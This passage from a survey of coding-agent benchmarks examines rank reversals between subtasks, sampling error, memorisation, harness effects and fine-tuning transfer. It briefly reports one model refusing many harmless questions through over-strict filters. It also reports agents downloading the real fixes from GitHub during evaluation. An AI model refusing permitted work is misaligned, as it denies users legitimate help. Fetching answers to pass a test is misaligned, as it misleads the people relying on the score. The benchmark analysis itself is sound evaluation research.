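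Equal scores can also hide different weaknesses. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 score equally on codebase questions. Raghavendra and colleagues found that when GPT models failed, they had mostly run experiments but left part of the question unanswered. Claude models that failed had most often explained the code without running it, even where the task asked for evidence from a run. Finer subtasks than the suite's own categories would have separated the two families.

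A better harness also doesn't help equally on every task. Siegel (2026), in *SWE Atlas is Complete*, says that models score noticeably higher in their makers' harnesses, where they explore and run code 1.5 to 2 times as much. That holds for GPT-5.4, which gains 4 to 6 points on each part in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 gains 10 points on refactoring and 4 on questions in Anthropic's Claude Code, but loses almost 5 on test writing. So Opus leads GPT-5.4 by 3 points on test writing when both use the minimal harness, but trails it by 6 when each uses its maker's.

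This seems to conflict with the wide lead that Claude models had in the OpenHands Index's testing category, but the two benchmarks use "testing" to mean different tasks. SWT-Bench requires a test that fails because of a reported bug, while SWE Atlas requires a set of tests that covers code that already works. A model could well be better at the first than at the second, and "good at testing" would then be too broad a description.

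### Four tasks in three languages

*OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) adds two types of task that the other suites lack and varies the programming language. It has 1,794 tasks of four types, built from 494 real issues in Python, Java and C++.

Bug fixing works as in SWE-bench. For test generation, the agent's tests must pass on the correct fix and fail on several "bad patches", which are plausible but wrong fixes that other models produced. For review response, the agent gets one of those bad patches with a review that explains the problem, and has to repair it. For style fixing, it gets a list of about nine violations from a style checker. The style score is

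score = max((resolved − new) / original, 0)

if the project's tests still pass, and 0 if any of them fails. Here *resolved* is the number of violations the agent removed, *new* is the number it introduced, and *original* is the number it started with.

These are the Python results for five models on the harness SWE-Agent, in percent:

| Model | Bug fixing | Test generation | Review response | Style fixing |
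|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.9 (1) | 14.6 (2) | 67.9 (1) | 61.2 (1) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.4 (2) | 18.7 (1) | 52.2 (2) | 54.0 (3) |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.3 (3) | 6.2 (4) | 30.5 (3) | 45.9 (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1 (4) | 14.0 (3) | 29.9 (4) | 57.0 (2) |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.5 (5) | 4.0 (5) | 17.7 (5) | 19.5 (5) |

The models rank in exactly the same order on review response as on bug fixing, which makes sense because both tasks end in a patch for the same kind of issue. Sonwane and colleagues report Pearson correlations with bug fixing, which compare scores rather than ranks, of 0.92 for review response, 0.76 for test generation and 0.51 for style fixing, averaged over the three languages. With five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant. The style-fixing average also looks too high, because the paper's C++ scores give a correlation of about 0.02, not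 the listed 0.46. Correcting that would lower the average to roughly 0.36.

The best evidence of a real reversal is in the middle of the table. GPT-5 mini beats Gemini 2.5 Flash at fixing bugs in all three languages, and Gemini beats GPT-5 mini at writing tests in all three:

| Language | Bug fixing: GPT-5 mini / Gemini 2.5 Flash | Test generation: GPT-5 mini / Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 47.3 / 38.1 | 6.2 / 14.0 |
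| C++ | 15.2 / 8.0 | 6.8 / 12.2 |
| Java | 22.0 / 14.7 | 2.7 / 4.9 |

Both Python gaps exceed two standard errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote some of the bad patches for Python, which might have helped it there, but it wrote none of the bad ones for C++ or Java, and the reversal appears in those languages too.

Another large change in rank is partly due to a spending limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is first at fixing Python bugs but third in Java and joint third in C++. Each attempt had a budget of $2, and on the bigger Java and C++ tasks Claude often spent it all before submitting a patch, which counted as a failure. When Sonwane and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the attempts that produced a patch, Claude led across the tasks. That correction probably goes too far, because it excludes the tasks on which Claude ran out of budget, and those are likely to be the hard ones. Even so, the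 published ranks for Java and C++ reflect the cost of using each model as much as its skill at fixing bugs.

Including the bad patches made the test-writing benchmark stricter and lowered scores sharply. In C++, DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 43.8% to 25.0%, and Qwen3-32B fell from 22.7% to 4.5%. DeepSeek's score was about twice Qwen's without the bad patches and more than five times Qwen's with them.

Sonwane and colleagues also compared SWE-Agent with Aider, which follows a more fixed sequence of steps, using Gemini 2.5 Flash in both. SWE-Agent was usually better, by margins that varied with the task. On review response, it scored 29.9% against Aider's 26.8% in Python, 31.6% against 25.3% in Java, and 13.6% against 4.5% in C++. On C++ bug fixing, it scored 8.0% against 1.8%. In Python, they report that SWE-Agent did better on bug fixing, tests and reviews, but do not list style fixing among its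 wins. They suggest that C++ work needs repeated rounds of compiling, running and reading errors, which an agent can choose to do but a fixed sequence mostly doesn't allow. Style fixing needs less exploration because the style checker's list already specifies what to change.

### The top of the table and the middle

All of these models now have successors. In autumn 2026, Scale AI's own leaderboards for Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* listed 24 systems for codebase questions and test writing. Each system is a model in a particular harness, and two models appear twice. The table shows the top seven systems on codebase questions, and the three others whose ranks differ by at least four places between the two tasks.

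| System | Codebase questions | Test writing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 63.2 (1) | 62.2 (2) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 60.0 (2) | 67.0 (1) |
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 59.1 (3) | 50.7 (5) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 57.3 (4) | 49.6 (6) |
| GLM 5.2 (mini-SWE-agent) | 48.1 (5) | 41.5 (10.5) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (mini-SWE-agent) | 47.0 (6) | 53.7 (4) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 46.0 (7) | 45.9 (7) |
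| Claude Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 39.0 (12) | 55.6 (3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (mini-SWE-agent) | 27.2 (18) | 27.1 (22) |
| Gemini 3 Flash (mini-SWE-agent) | 8.2 (24) | 30.3 (19) |

Across all 24 systems, the rank correlation is 0.91, and 20 systems move by three places or fewer. Claude Fable 5 moves furthest, from twelfth to third, but much of that change is unrelated to understanding code. Scale Labs explains that the model's security filters refused an unusual number of harmless questions, each of which was scored 0. These refusals distort the table just as the verbose models' zeros did in FAUN-Eval. Without Fable 5, the correlation is 0.95.

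Systems that rank high on questions and tests also tend to rank high on refactoring. An earlier table from Scale Labs has Fable 5 first on refactoring at 54.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 second at 48.6%. For the 13 systems with scores on all three parts, refactoring has a rank correlation of 0.89 with questions and 0.90 with tests.

The same few models now lead on most of these tasks, and newer versions tend to improve on all of them. Raghavendra and colleagues tracked Claude Opus from version 4.1 to 4.7 on samples of 30 tasks per part, and all three scores rose with every release. This alone will tend to keep systems released months apart in the same order across tasks, which raises the correlations.

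Changes of rank are more common lower in the rankings, partly because the scores there are close. On test writing, the ten systems ranked seventh to sixteenth in the Scale Labs table are within 10 points of one another, each with a margin of error of about 6. GLM 5.2 could therefore fall from fifth on questions to joint tenth on tests without being much worse at tests than the systems ranked near it.

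Ranks can also make the leading models look more alike than they are. GPT-6 Astra scores less than 1 point below Claude Fable 5.1 on codebase questions but 16 points below it on test writing, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Yet its rank drops only from third to fifth.

Issue resolution, the task that most people use to compare coding models, now agrees poorly with the others. Five models appear both on the Vals AI leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified and in the SWE Atlas tables:

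| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Codebase questions | Test writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | 63.2 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4 | 27.2 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2 | 46.0 | 45.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0 | 39.0 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 57.3 | 49.6 |

The rank correlation between SWE-bench Verified and each of the other two columns is 0.1. Five models are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the test setups differed. Vals AI ran every model on mini-SWE-agent, while Scale Labs ran all of these except DeepSeek in their makers' harnesses, and Vals AI's DeepSeek is an August version that may be newer than the one Scale Labs used. But DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Claude Opus 4.8 by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and trails it by 30 on questions and 23 on tests, while the harness effects in SWE Atlas were at most about 10 points. Most likely, SWE-bench Verified no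 longer measures a difference that the newer tasks still measure, because it is nearly saturated and its answers have leaked.

Different models can lead on the same set of tasks, depending on how their work is scored. In July, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported two pass rates for the same models. The "tasteful" rate includes judgments of design and taste, which the basic rate leaves out.

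| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% (1) | 15.9% (4) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% (2) | 29.1% (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% (3) | 25.0% (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% (4) | 17.4% (3) |

GPT-5.5 ranks first of the four at producing working code, but last when the code must also meet the benchmark's standard of taste. A judge model decides part of the second score, so its preferences affect the result. Later that month, Snorkel AI reported that it now averages the verdicts of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, partly because of concerns about bias. SWE Atlas uses a single judge, Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude models lead its table.

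## How much of the difference is chance, memorisation or tooling

Two models can swap ranks between subtasks even if their relative ability is the same on both. The swap can result from chance, training data that included the answers to one of the tests, or a harness that happens to suit one of the models.

### Sampling error

The test-writing part of SWE Atlas has 90 tasks, and the two best models on the minimal harness each solved about 40% of them. The standard error of that score is √(0.4 × 0.6/90), or about 5 percentage points. If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or about 7 points. A gap would then have to be roughly 14 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Neighbouring models in that eight-model ranking were at most about 7 points apart.

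In practice, the sampling errors in the two scores are correlated because both models attempt the same tasks. An unusually hard sample lowers both scores but has little effect on the gap between them. A paired comparison uses only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails, because the rest don't show which model is better.

Suppose only one of the two models solves the task in 18 of the 90 cases. If the models were equally good, each of those 18 would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. That split is a gap of 10 tasks, or 11 points. Pairing therefore reduces the required gap from 14 points to 11, and reduces it further when the two models tend to fail on the same tasks.

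Noise also lowers the correlation between two tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman, who gave his name to the rank correlation, worked out by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

A test's *reliability* is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between the models. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and noise adds a standard error of 5, the reliability is 10²/(10² + 5²) = 0.8. Two such tests would correlate at only about 0.8 even if they measured exactly the same ability. For closely matched models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability falls to 0.5 and so does the correlation. (The formula is for ordinary correlations, but rank correlations behave similarly. The noise that counts is the part that models don't share.)

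### The same work, sampled twice

In *APEX-SWE*, Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models on a private set of 200 tasks and a public set of 50. Each set is half integration tasks (connecting several services into a working system) and half observability tasks (diagnosing a failure from logs and developers' chat). Since both sets contain the same mix, changes in rank between them should come mostly from sampling.

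Six of the eleven models kept their rank. These are the other five:

| Model | 200 tasks | Rank | 50 tasks | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.0% | 4 | 44.0% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 30.8% | 5 | 40.7% | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.3% | 6 | 50.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 29.0% | 7 | 38.7% | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.8% | 8 | 41.3% | 6 |

The rank correlation between the two sets is 0.94 across all eleven models but only 0.3 among these five, because their scores on the larger set are so close. Kimi K2.5 trails GPT-5.2 Codex by half a point on one set and leads it by 9 points on the other. This reversal would have looked like specialisation if the sets had been called "localization" and "editing".

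The check is imperfect because every model scored higher on the public set, by 12.8 points on average. Kottamasu and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, but the difference is larger than sampling would usually produce, so the public tasks are probably also easier.

The rank correlation between integration and observability, with 100 private tasks of each, is 0.59. That is well below 0.94, which suggests that the kind of work matters too. The largest reversal is between Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Grok scores 36.3% on integration to DeepSeek's 11.7%, but 5.7% on observability to DeepSeek's 20.0%. The gap changes by 39 points, more than five standard errors, which is too much for chance even in the most extreme of 55 pairs of models. It is less clear whether the change reflects ability, because both models had trouble with the tools.

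### Large gaps on single tasks

In *IDE-Bench*, Mateega, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models five attempts at each of 80 tasks, with tools like those in a programmer's code editor. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 87.5% of the tasks at least once and GPT-5.1 Codex Max solved 85%, so they nearly tied overall. Yet on one task, from a system that handles event callbacks, Codex Max scored 100% and Haiku 0%. Mateega and colleagues found several such gaps and concluded that task-level specialisation "dominates aggregate rankings".

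The 100-point gaps would probably recur if the same models tried the same tasks again, because luck would produce few of them. The scores on single tasks seem to be shares of five attempts, since one of them is 60%. If two models each had an even chance of solving a task on each attempt, one would succeed five times and the other fail five times in about 1 case in 512. The five leading models form ten pairs, which makes 800 comparisons over 80 tasks, so luck would produce one or two 100-point gaps if every task were a coin toss. These models solve most of the tasks nearly every time, so the expected number is lower still.

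They are still extremes that the team picked from many comparisons, and the leading models mostly solve the same tasks. The paper's overlap figures imply that GPT-5.2 solved 76 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 71, with 70 in common. GPT-5.2 also solved all 68 tasks that Codex Max solved.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all scored 0% on the showcase task, although each passed 11 of its 12 tests (91.7%) on every attempt. Mateega and colleagues suspect that a formatting detail or an edge case caused the failures. Elsewhere in the paper they use the same task as evidence of skill with asynchronous TypeScript, but one failed test is weak evidence of that.

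*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) avoids this problem by giving partial credit. Engineers wrote 100 tasks for codebases they knew, and seven models attempted each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference of 3.6 points. The margin of error on that difference is about 7 points if the two scores are treated as independent and between 5 and 6 if they are paired by task, so the lead is not statistically significant either way.

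The two models have similar averages but often did well on different tasks. Their task scores have a correlation of 0.42 and differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks. Opus scored higher on eight of these and Astra on six.

Chance variation between runs explains very little of the difference. On a typical task, the standard deviation between runs is 13.6 points for Opus and 7.3 for Astra. Averaging five runs reduces this noise to about 6 and 3 points, while the standard deviations of the average scores across tasks are about 24 and 28. Both sets of averages are therefore more than 90% reliable, and correcting for noise with Spearman's formula raises the correlation between them only from 0.42 to 0.44.

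The 14 large gaps, however, provide no information beyond the correlation. If the differences between the two models followed a bell curve with this spread, about 16 tasks in 100 would show a gap of 40 points or more. So the large gaps don't suggest a separate group of tasks on which one model performs unusually badly.

The correlation may be low partly because of how the benchmark was made. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected final tasks that were difficult for frontier models, which removes many that both leaders would have solved. Their grading can also turn one mistake into a large gap, because some tasks score 0 if the model fails a single condition, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. On a task about cancelling jobs in a queue, which they give as the clearest case, Opus scored 0 on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6%.

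Even if the gap on each task is repeatable, the eight tasks on which Opus is far ahead are evidence of a capability profile only if they share a feature that predicts its lead on new tasks.

### Remembered locations

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested how much models remember of the public projects behind SWE-bench. They gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

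Some issues mention the file, so the team also calculated scores for only the issues that contain no file path or import statement. Of these, o3 got 70% right in SWE-bench Verified, 50% in a set of mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 47% in a set from popular projects that SWE-bench doesn't use.

A model could guess the right file without having seen the fix, just as anyone who knows Django well might look for its username validators in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. Such familiarity could explain the lower score on other projects, but not the drop from 70% to 50% on newer issues from the same projects. Either o3 remembers particular bugs, or the newer issues are harder to match to a file.

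The models recalled the edits less well. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that needed to change and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. In the best model's output, 35% of five-token sequences matched the real fix, compared with 14% on outside projects. Another experiment gave models only the code that comes before a fix and asked them to continue it. They reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 12% to 32% of tasks. Exact reproduction is a much stricter test than naming a file, so these percentages don't show how much weaker the recall is.

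Memory probably inflates localization scores more than editing scores. A file path is short and recurs in import statements, error messages and other issues, while a patch is longer and may appear in only a few places. A model that remembers only the path has the whole answer to a localization task, but in an editing task it still has to write the change. *BenchChecker* (2026) points out that even a fully remembered patch doesn't help a model that applies it in the wrong place.

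In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. They revealed each issue in SWE-bench Verified piece by piece and had experts judge whether a model mentioned details it hadn't yet been told. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, but the share of tasks on which a model recalled the patch or the tests could be as low as 18%.

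They then disguised the projects. A program renamed files, classes and functions consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also reordered definitions, rewrote some of the code without changing what it does, and reworded the issue. The bugs and the tests stayed the same, but pass rates fell:

| Model | Original | Disguised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
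| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

(The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop isn't comparable with the others.)

The two models the team analysed in detail used more than 80% of their extra actions to explore the project and fewer than 20% to edit and test. On one Django issue, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and arrived at the same patch. So familiarity with a project mostly reduces searching, as one would expect if it inflates localization scores.

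The new names might themselves make the tasks harder, since "ledger" is an odd word for a database query. To test this, the team also disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without, which suggests that the disguise itself doesn't make tasks harder. But a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which a test this small could easily miss.

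Memorisation can reverse a ranking only if it helps one model more than the other. GPT-5.4 mini led GPT-5.1 by 2.2 points on the original projects and trailed it by 0.6 on the disguised ones. Both gaps are too small to mean much, but a larger difference in memorisation could make a model look especially good at localisation on public code and not on a company's private code.

### Harnesses and edit formats

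Brand and Denain concluded in 2025 that the harness determines a SWE-bench Verified score as much as the model does. Large differences still turn up. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro of 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. But across many benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times as large as the gap between the best and worst harness. (That ratio depends on how many weak models the comparison includes.)

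Most harness comparisons run each pairing of model and harness once, so they can't separate the harness's effect from chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. They also cut off internet access, because in early trials 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had downloaded the real fix from GitHub.

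On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness, and no harness was consistently best. Switching the model changed the outcome of 26%.

Some combinations of model and harness did differ, though, and they can be enough to reverse a ranking. These are the numbers of hard tasks that two of the models solved, in two runs each:

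| Harness | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | HY4 Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24, 23 | 23, 24 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 21, 20 | 26, 24 |
| OpenCode | 27, 27 | 21, 24 |

HY4 is ahead in mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek is ahead in OpenCode, and they tie in Claude Code. The pair was hand-picked and compared on only 45 tasks, so the exact gaps are uncertain. DeepSeek's 14-point gain from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode held up over two runs, but on 445 easier tasks the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. A harness can therefore favour a model on one set of tasks and not on another.

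In one case Liu and Han found a likely cause. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set. OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. Responses hit the limit in 34 attempts, and 33 of those attempts failed. This would not have affected a model that writes shorter responses.

The effect of a harness can also depend on the kind of work, as the OmniCode results suggested. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that one harness solved 69% of tasks that required writing new software, while two others each solved 38%. With only 16 attempts per harness, that is 11 successes against 6. On bug fixing, one of those two others did better than the first. On scientific tasks, *SciWorkBench* (2026) reports that one model, Seed2.1 Pro, did better in Codex for biology and chemistry but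 in Claude Code for physics.

The required edit format is a narrower case of the same problem, because it affects editing scores but not localization scores. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) compared ways of writing the same changes and found that a small model averaged 51.8% over five tests when it wrote out the full code, but 35.0% when it wrote a conventional patch with line numbers. Format seems to matter less for stronger models. In *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 did about equally well with whole files and with a search-and-replace format. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) likewise cites results from Aider in which weaker models more often produced patches that the harness couldn't apply. A strict format could therefore lower a weaker model's editing rank even if it had identified the right change, much as stray explanations reduced two models' localization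 scores to zero in FAUN-Eval.

A similar problem may explain the swap between Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 in *APEX-SWE*. On observability tasks, more than a third of Grok's calls to the tool that replaces text in a file failed at the first attempt. Those tasks require patches to existing code, so the failures could partly explain Grok's low score of 5.7%. But DeepSeek scored 20.0% even though nearly half of its calls to the file viewer failed. Poor checking is another possible cause of Grok's low score, since 86% of its attempts ended with edits it hadn't verified.

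### Evidence of a real reversal

Suppose one model leads another by 5 points at localization and trails it by 5 at editing. A study would test the 10-point change in the gap, and the error in that change combines the errors of both tests. If the models get different results on a fifth of the tasks in each subtask, the study would need about 310 tasks per subtask to detect the change four times out of five. Detecting a 20-point change would take only about 80. The parts of SWE Atlas have between 70 and 124 tasks each.

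Researchers also need to choose the pair of models before looking at the results, or choose it using half the tasks and test it on the other half. Otherwise, the most extreme pair will appear to show a real difference even if the difference is due to chance. Both subtasks should use the same kind of score.

To rule out memorisation, researchers need tasks that are newer than both models or come from unpublished code. If the localization lead shrinks on those tasks while the editing scores hold steady, the lead came from familiarity. To rule out tooling, they need to run both models in at least two harnesses, repeat each run, and check the logs for malformed tool calls and cut-off responses.

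None of the best candidates has yet passed all the checks for chance, memorisation and tooling. The comparison between Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 passes the check for chance but not the one for tooling. Gemini 3 Flash was relatively strong at writing tests in two benchmarks with different harnesses, but both used public projects, so memorisation isn't ruled out. The reversal between GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in OmniCode held in three programming languages, but it too was measured on public code, and in only one harness. Running that pair again in a second harness would be the cheapest next step.

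## How training for one task shapes performance on others

If a model really is better at one subtask than another, its training is the most likely cause. Comparing finished models can't confirm this, because they differ in size, data and much else. A better experiment is to train one model further on one task and score it on several tasks before and after.

### How post-training can favour one subtask

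A language model first learns to predict text by training on a large collection of writing and code. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant or agent, using one or both of two methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example solutions. For a coding agent, each example is usually a *trajectory*, the full record of one successful attempt, often by a stronger model. Training reduces

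loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the trajectory. A closing tag has as much weight in this sum as a piece of the line that fixes the bug, so the model learns an output format along with a way of solving problems.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Many current methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt earns the same reward. If each of eight attempts passes with probability q, and the reward is simply pass or fail, all eight get the same reward with probability

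q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate this as 66% for q = 0.05, 43% for q = 0.1 and under 1% for q = 0.5. A model therefore learns the most from tasks it can already do about half the time, which may widen the gap between a subtask it has half learned and one it rarely gets right.

Most public training sets for coding agents contain only issue-fixing tasks, but *HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than 70% of real requests to these agents are for other tasks.

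### Seven models trained to fix issues

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested whether training on issue fixing helps with other work on the same code. They chose Django, which supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, and made three tasks from version 4.0.4:

| Task | What the model receives | What it returns |
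|---|---|---|
| Generation | A method's signature and description, and the rest of its file | The whole method |
| Completion | The file up to about halfway through the method | The remaining lines |
| Repair | The file with one broken method, and the error output from Django's tests | The corrected method |

Each task has 359 test cases. The team found the tests relevant to a method by replacing its body with `return None` and noting which of Django's own tests failed. An answer is correct if it passes all of those tests. A fourth benchmark, LiveCodeBench, supplied 341 self-contained programming problems unrelated to Django. The models had no harness and gave a single reply to each prompt.

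The team scored seven public models that other groups had trained for issue fixing, and the base model that each group had started from. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Base model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| Skywork-SWE | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
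| OpenHands LM 32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Qwen3-32B | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |

All seven models improved greatly on SWE-bench Verified. On the other four benchmarks, scores fell in 18 of 28 cases and rose in 10. Four models got worse on at least three of those four benchmarks (the paper's text gives five models, but its table shows four).

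The losses are mostly in completion and repair, where six of the seven models got worse. Six of the ten gains are in generation. The repair result is surprising because correcting a broken method looks more like fixing an issue than the other tasks do. SWE-agent-LM-32B gained 33.2 points on SWE-bench but lost 7.2 on repair, dropping from 170 correct answers to 144. That drop is about two standard errors if the two repair scores are independent. The other three models with the same base also lost at least 5.6 points, but all four are compared with the same base score, so a lucky result for the base model would make them all look worse.

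SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B account for 87% of the net loss on the three Django tasks, while the other five models lost an average of 1.6 points per task. The table is therefore much better evidence that training on issue fixing does not help with these tasks than that it hurts performance on them.

### Wrong format or lost ability

Shibaev and colleagues found that these two models sometimes did not follow the requested output format. On generation, SWE-agent-LM-7B gave answers that could not be run for 113 methods that the 7B base model had written correctly, because it wrapped its code in tags instead of returning a bare method. Another 54 answers had faulty indentation.

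Across all seven models, formatting and parsing problems caused 47.2% of the changes from a right answer to a wrong one, and mistakes in the code itself caused the other 52.8%. Not all of these coding mistakes reflect lost ability, because any retrained model gets some tasks wrong that it used to get right, and vice versa. SWE-agent-LM-32B kept 213 correct answers on generation, which implies that it lost 17 and gained 26. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five.

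The team also ran two of the trained models and their base models in the harness SWE-agent, with ten steps to write each method:

| Model | One reply, no harness | SWE-agent, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

On the same methods, SWE-agent-LM-7B scores 47 points lower than its base model without the harness and 25 points higher with the harness. Neither number alone shows whether training made the model better or worse at writing methods. The step limit also lowers scores in the harness. With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5%, but the team didn't repeat that run with the base model, so part of the trained model's lead may come from finishing in fewer steps.

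### Fine-tuning on one Django task

In a second experiment, Shibaev and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on each Django task separately, using 3,180 training methods. They kept related classes together, so that a model never trained on the parent or child of a class in the test. The changes in points are:

| Base model | Trained on | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
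| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Generation | **+7.0** | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Completion | +2.0 | **+14.5** | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | **+8.9** | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Generation | **+5.3** | −0.8 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Completion | −33.2 | **+13.1** | −16.4 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Repair | +2.8 | +0.3 | **+23.1** | −0.3 |

All six fine-tunes improved on their own task. Of the 18 changes on other tasks, 13 are losses and 5 are gains.

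Completion training had the largest side effects. It raised the 32B model's completion score by 14.5 points but cut its repair score by 22.8. The output format could explain the drop, since a completion answer contains only the remaining lines of a method, while a repair needs the whole method. The team gives this explanation for the 7B model, whose generation score also collapsed. It fits the 32B model less well, because generation also needs a whole method and that model's generation score rose by 2 points. The cause of its repair loss is unclear without a breakdown of its errors.

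All these scores come from single runs in which the model always chose the most probable next token, so changes of 2 or 3 points mean little. The base models are small and old. The team fine-tuned them lightly, with three passes over the data and updates to a small set of added parameters, and didn't try to improve on the standard settings. More careful fine-tuning might do less harm.

The most important limit on the results for the seven public models is that, apart from the small harness check, the experiment couldn't have detected an improvement in searching. Issue-fixing trajectories consist largely of searching a project, but these tasks give the model the right file. The experiment does show that a higher SWE-bench score is poor evidence of better completion or repair, so the team recommends testing on several tasks. Two untuned Qwen models also swap ranks between SWE-bench and completion.

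### Training on a mixture of tasks

Researchers find more transfer when they test agents in a harness. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) introduces SWE-Playground, a system that generates its own training projects. A language model proposes a project and divides it into tasks the size of a pull request. One agent sets up the files, another writes strict tests, and a third writes the code. The system can then create other kinds of task by planting a bug in the finished project or deleting the body of every function.

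The team collected 704 trajectories from 28 such projects: 280 for general development, 213 for issue fixing, 183 for writing tests that reproduce a bug, and 28 for rebuilding a whole library. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on different parts of this set. These are the results for issue fixing, on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training trajectories | Number | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8% |
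| General development | 280 | 8.6% |
| Issue fixing | 213 | 11.0% |
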